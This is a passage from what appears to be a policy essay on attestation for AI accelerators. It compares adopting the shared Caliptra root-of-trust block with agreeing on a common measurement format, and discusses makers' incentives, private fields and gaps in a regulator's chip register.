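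The most serious objection is that a flaw in a shared block affects every maker at once. The secure-boot flaw in Caliptra's ROM shows that this danger is real. With separate designs, one attack is less likely to work on every maker's chips. An operator worried about this could buy accelerators with different roots of trust and still require the common format, but it would lose the shared audit and have to ask each maker for its own.

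A format is also easier to introduce than Caliptra, which can't be added to chips already in use. Firmware updates could allow some of those chips to report their measurements in a new format.

Makers may not want customers to be able to switch easily. A company with popular accelerators and its own verification service gains little from a format that lets customers verify a competitor's chips the same way. It can also nominally adopt the format but put the important information in private fields, since the Open Compute Project allows up to five. Buyers can respond by accepting only accelerators that pass on the four compulsory items, but a buyer short of accelerators is unlikely to insist on this.

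Still, people from companies with no known commitment to Caliptra have worked on the common formats. A Broadcom engineer is helping to write the rules for owners' certificates, and a Huawei employee co-wrote CoRIM. Their participation doesn't commit either company to using the results, but it suggests that agreement on formats is more likely than agreement on a chip block.

If a maker doesn't join the shared identity scheme, an operator can leave its accelerators out of the confidential service or not buy them. A regulator doesn't have these options. If a large maker stays out, its chips will be missing from the register from the start, and no check of the registered chips will reveal them.
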